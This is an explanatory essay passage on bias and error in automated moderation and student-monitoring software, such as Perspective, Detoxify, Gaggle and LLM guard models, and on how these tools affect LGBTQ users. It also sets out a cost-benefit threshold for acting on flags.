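Telling the software who is speaking to whom would help, but Díaz and colleagues explain why it would not be enough. Someone new to drag may take a mock insult as a real one. Two homophobes may happily exchange anti-gay slurs, so mutual consent doesn't make a conversation harmless to others. On Twitter, strangers also read messages meant for friends. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to take into account the sender, the target and the earlier conversation, and they admit this means holding more personal data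 about people who are already at risk.

A larger comparison on Twitter used Detoxify, another trained classifier. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that the less common a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. The researchers blame the classifier, which is plausible given how badly Detoxify handled reclaimed slurs in the later test by Dorn and colleagues. But average scores can't establish that the classifier is at fault, because non-binary users also received tweets with higher scores, and people answering abuse tend to swear.

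### Software that monitors students

Gaggle sells American schools software that scans students' accounts. It searches for keywords such as "suicide" and "bomb", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025), and uses machine-learning algorithms to look for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, according to Newsday. Neither description mentions an LLM. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complains that Gaggle keeps the details secret.

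Gaggle's keywords once included "gay", "lesbian" and "queer". According to the Online News Association's *The Spy Tech That Followed Kids Home*, Mark Keierleber of The 74, an education news site, obtained 1,300 Gaggle incident reports from Minneapolis covering the first six months of the pandemic. According to Privacy International, administrators told some Minneapolis parents that the software had flagged their child's writing for words such as "gay" and "lesbian", without any context. Senators Warren, Markey and Blumenthal raised concerns about this kind of monitoring, but a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021) cites The 74's Minneapolis reporting, so the letter and the reporting are not independent evidence.

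Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, defended the practice much as one might defend BullySpace. Instinct Magazine quotes him as saying that the software "provides more benefits for students in these vulnerable groups" because its purpose is to prevent bullying. Bullies do use these words, but students also use them to write about themselves.

The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, returned a $25,000 donation from Gaggle within hours of an article by Keierleber, according to *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company* (Keierleber, 2022). *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* (Downes) reports that Gaggle has since stopped flagging "gay" and "lesbian", citing greater acceptance of queer students. This kind of repair is simple with a word list, because deleting an entry ends the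 alerts that depend on it. The deletion may also have let some anti-gay bullying go undetected. Judging whether the change was worthwhile would require knowing how many of the old alerts concerned bullying and how many concerned students describing themselves.

An Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025) found that Gaggle sent the Lawrence, Kansas, school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials considered almost two thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, a school called in nearly a whole photography class over suspected nudity, but the students involved said their pictures contained none.

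The over-flagging rate depends on how many harmless items the software scanned, and that number is missing, so the two-thirds figure does not show how often the software misjudges what it reads. If students wrote a million harmless documents and messages in those months, 800 mistaken alerts would be a rate of 0.08%. If they wrote 10,000, it would be 8%. A lawsuit described by The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, alleges that Gaggle's contractors review flags before the district does. If so, the software probably made more mistakes than the district saw. The district also cannot work out whether gay students get more than their share of false alarms, because it has no list of who is gay.

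The same suit, which students filed in August 2025, alleges that the software scanned every student's school account around the clock without individual suspicion. It also alleges that the software seized student artwork and intercepted appeals for help that students may have sent to teachers, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025). The district has switched to a different product and denies breaking the law. In 2026 a federal judge found that the district had violated the Kansas Open Records Act by not answering students' requests for records about the switch (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*). The ruling did not address whether the monitoring was accurate or legal.

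In March 2026 a court ruled against the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had sued a Texas school district for records of its monitoring, according to the institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*.

### Moderation on large platforms

A large platform may remove a post because of a written rule, a classifier or a human reviewer, so it is hard to trace a pattern in the removals to any one of them. In the two best-known failures that Sabadin and colleagues discuss, moderation missed harmful content. An independent assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company did too little before 2018 to keep people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International later reported that Meta's moderation had failed to respond properly to attacks on Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both findings concern the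 company's moderation as a whole, not a specific word list, trained classifier or LLM.

Sabadin and colleagues link these failures to language, because the people most exposed spoke the languages that the systems handled worst. Perspective similarly scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. BullySpace's design would lead one to expect missed abuse wherever nobody had written down the relevant knowledge, but stereotypes are not needed to explain a gap this large.

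LLMs add another way for policy to affect the outcome. Operators of guard models, which are built for moderation, write the definition of harm into the prompt, so two sites can run the same model, such as Llama Guard, and make different mistakes. OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the service's name. If wrongful removals of queer users' posts rose from May to June, the cause might be a new model, a new rule or a change in what people were posting.

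GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, has warned that AI systems are starting to repeat the anti-LGBTQ bias of social platforms, including the suppression of legitimate speech (Axios, *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*, 2026). The warning is a reason to investigate, but it does not provide an error rate. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a review, attributes disproportionate removals to algorithms trained on majority-group data. That may be true of many classifiers, but it would not explain Gaggle's error, which came from an entry on its keyword list.

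Appeals can show that particular removals were wrong, but they are a poor measure of bias between groups, because a group that has given up on appealing will seem better treated than it is. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 200 posts by each of two groups and restores every post whose author appeals. If half the authors in one group appeal and a tenth of those in the other do, the records will show 100 mistakes against the first group and 20 against the second. Independent researchers could correct for this by sampling the removed posts themselves, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that platforms have restricted researchers' access to data since 2024, while cutting their moderation staff.

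### What a wrong flag costs

The same mistaken score can lead to a question on the sender's screen, a deleted post or a call to a parent. Let p be the probability that a message is abusive, B the good that an action does if the message is abusive, and C the harm it does if the message is harmless. On average, acting does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C ÷ (B + C)

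How high p should be before a site acts depends on the action, as some invented numbers illustrate. A prompt of the kind the BullySpace team proposed delays an innocent sender by a few seconds. If stopping a real insult does nine times as much good as a needless prompt does harm, the site should show the prompt whenever p is above 10%. Deleting a friendly post silences someone and may break up a conversation. If that harm equals the good of deleting a real insult, the cut-off rises to 50%. If alerting a school about an innocent message does nine times as much harm as a correct alert does good, the cut-off is 90%.

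When an alert concerns a possible suicide, B may be a life, so many false alarms are tolerable. Some school staff see little harm in them. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told The Hechinger Report that alerts are a chance to meet students and build a relationship. Nearly 2,200 students there, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. But B depends on what the school can do after an alert. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report on such software for the research organization RAND, points out that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counselors. The report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

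The formula also needs p to be an accurate probability. Perspective's scores are based on an assumed even split between toxic and harmless text, so they do not provide that probability for a real school or website.

C also differs between students. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, an Associated Press story copied by Value the Markets, reports that Gaggle records released by Vancouver showed at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay, being transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. Even a correct alert can out a student, since a student in real danger may mention both suicide and a secret in the same document. A student whose violent short story sets off the software has an awkward talk with the principal and the matter ends there, but a student whose parents learn from the school that their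 child is gay can't take the information back. The software would therefore do more harm to the second student even if it made mistakes about both equally often.
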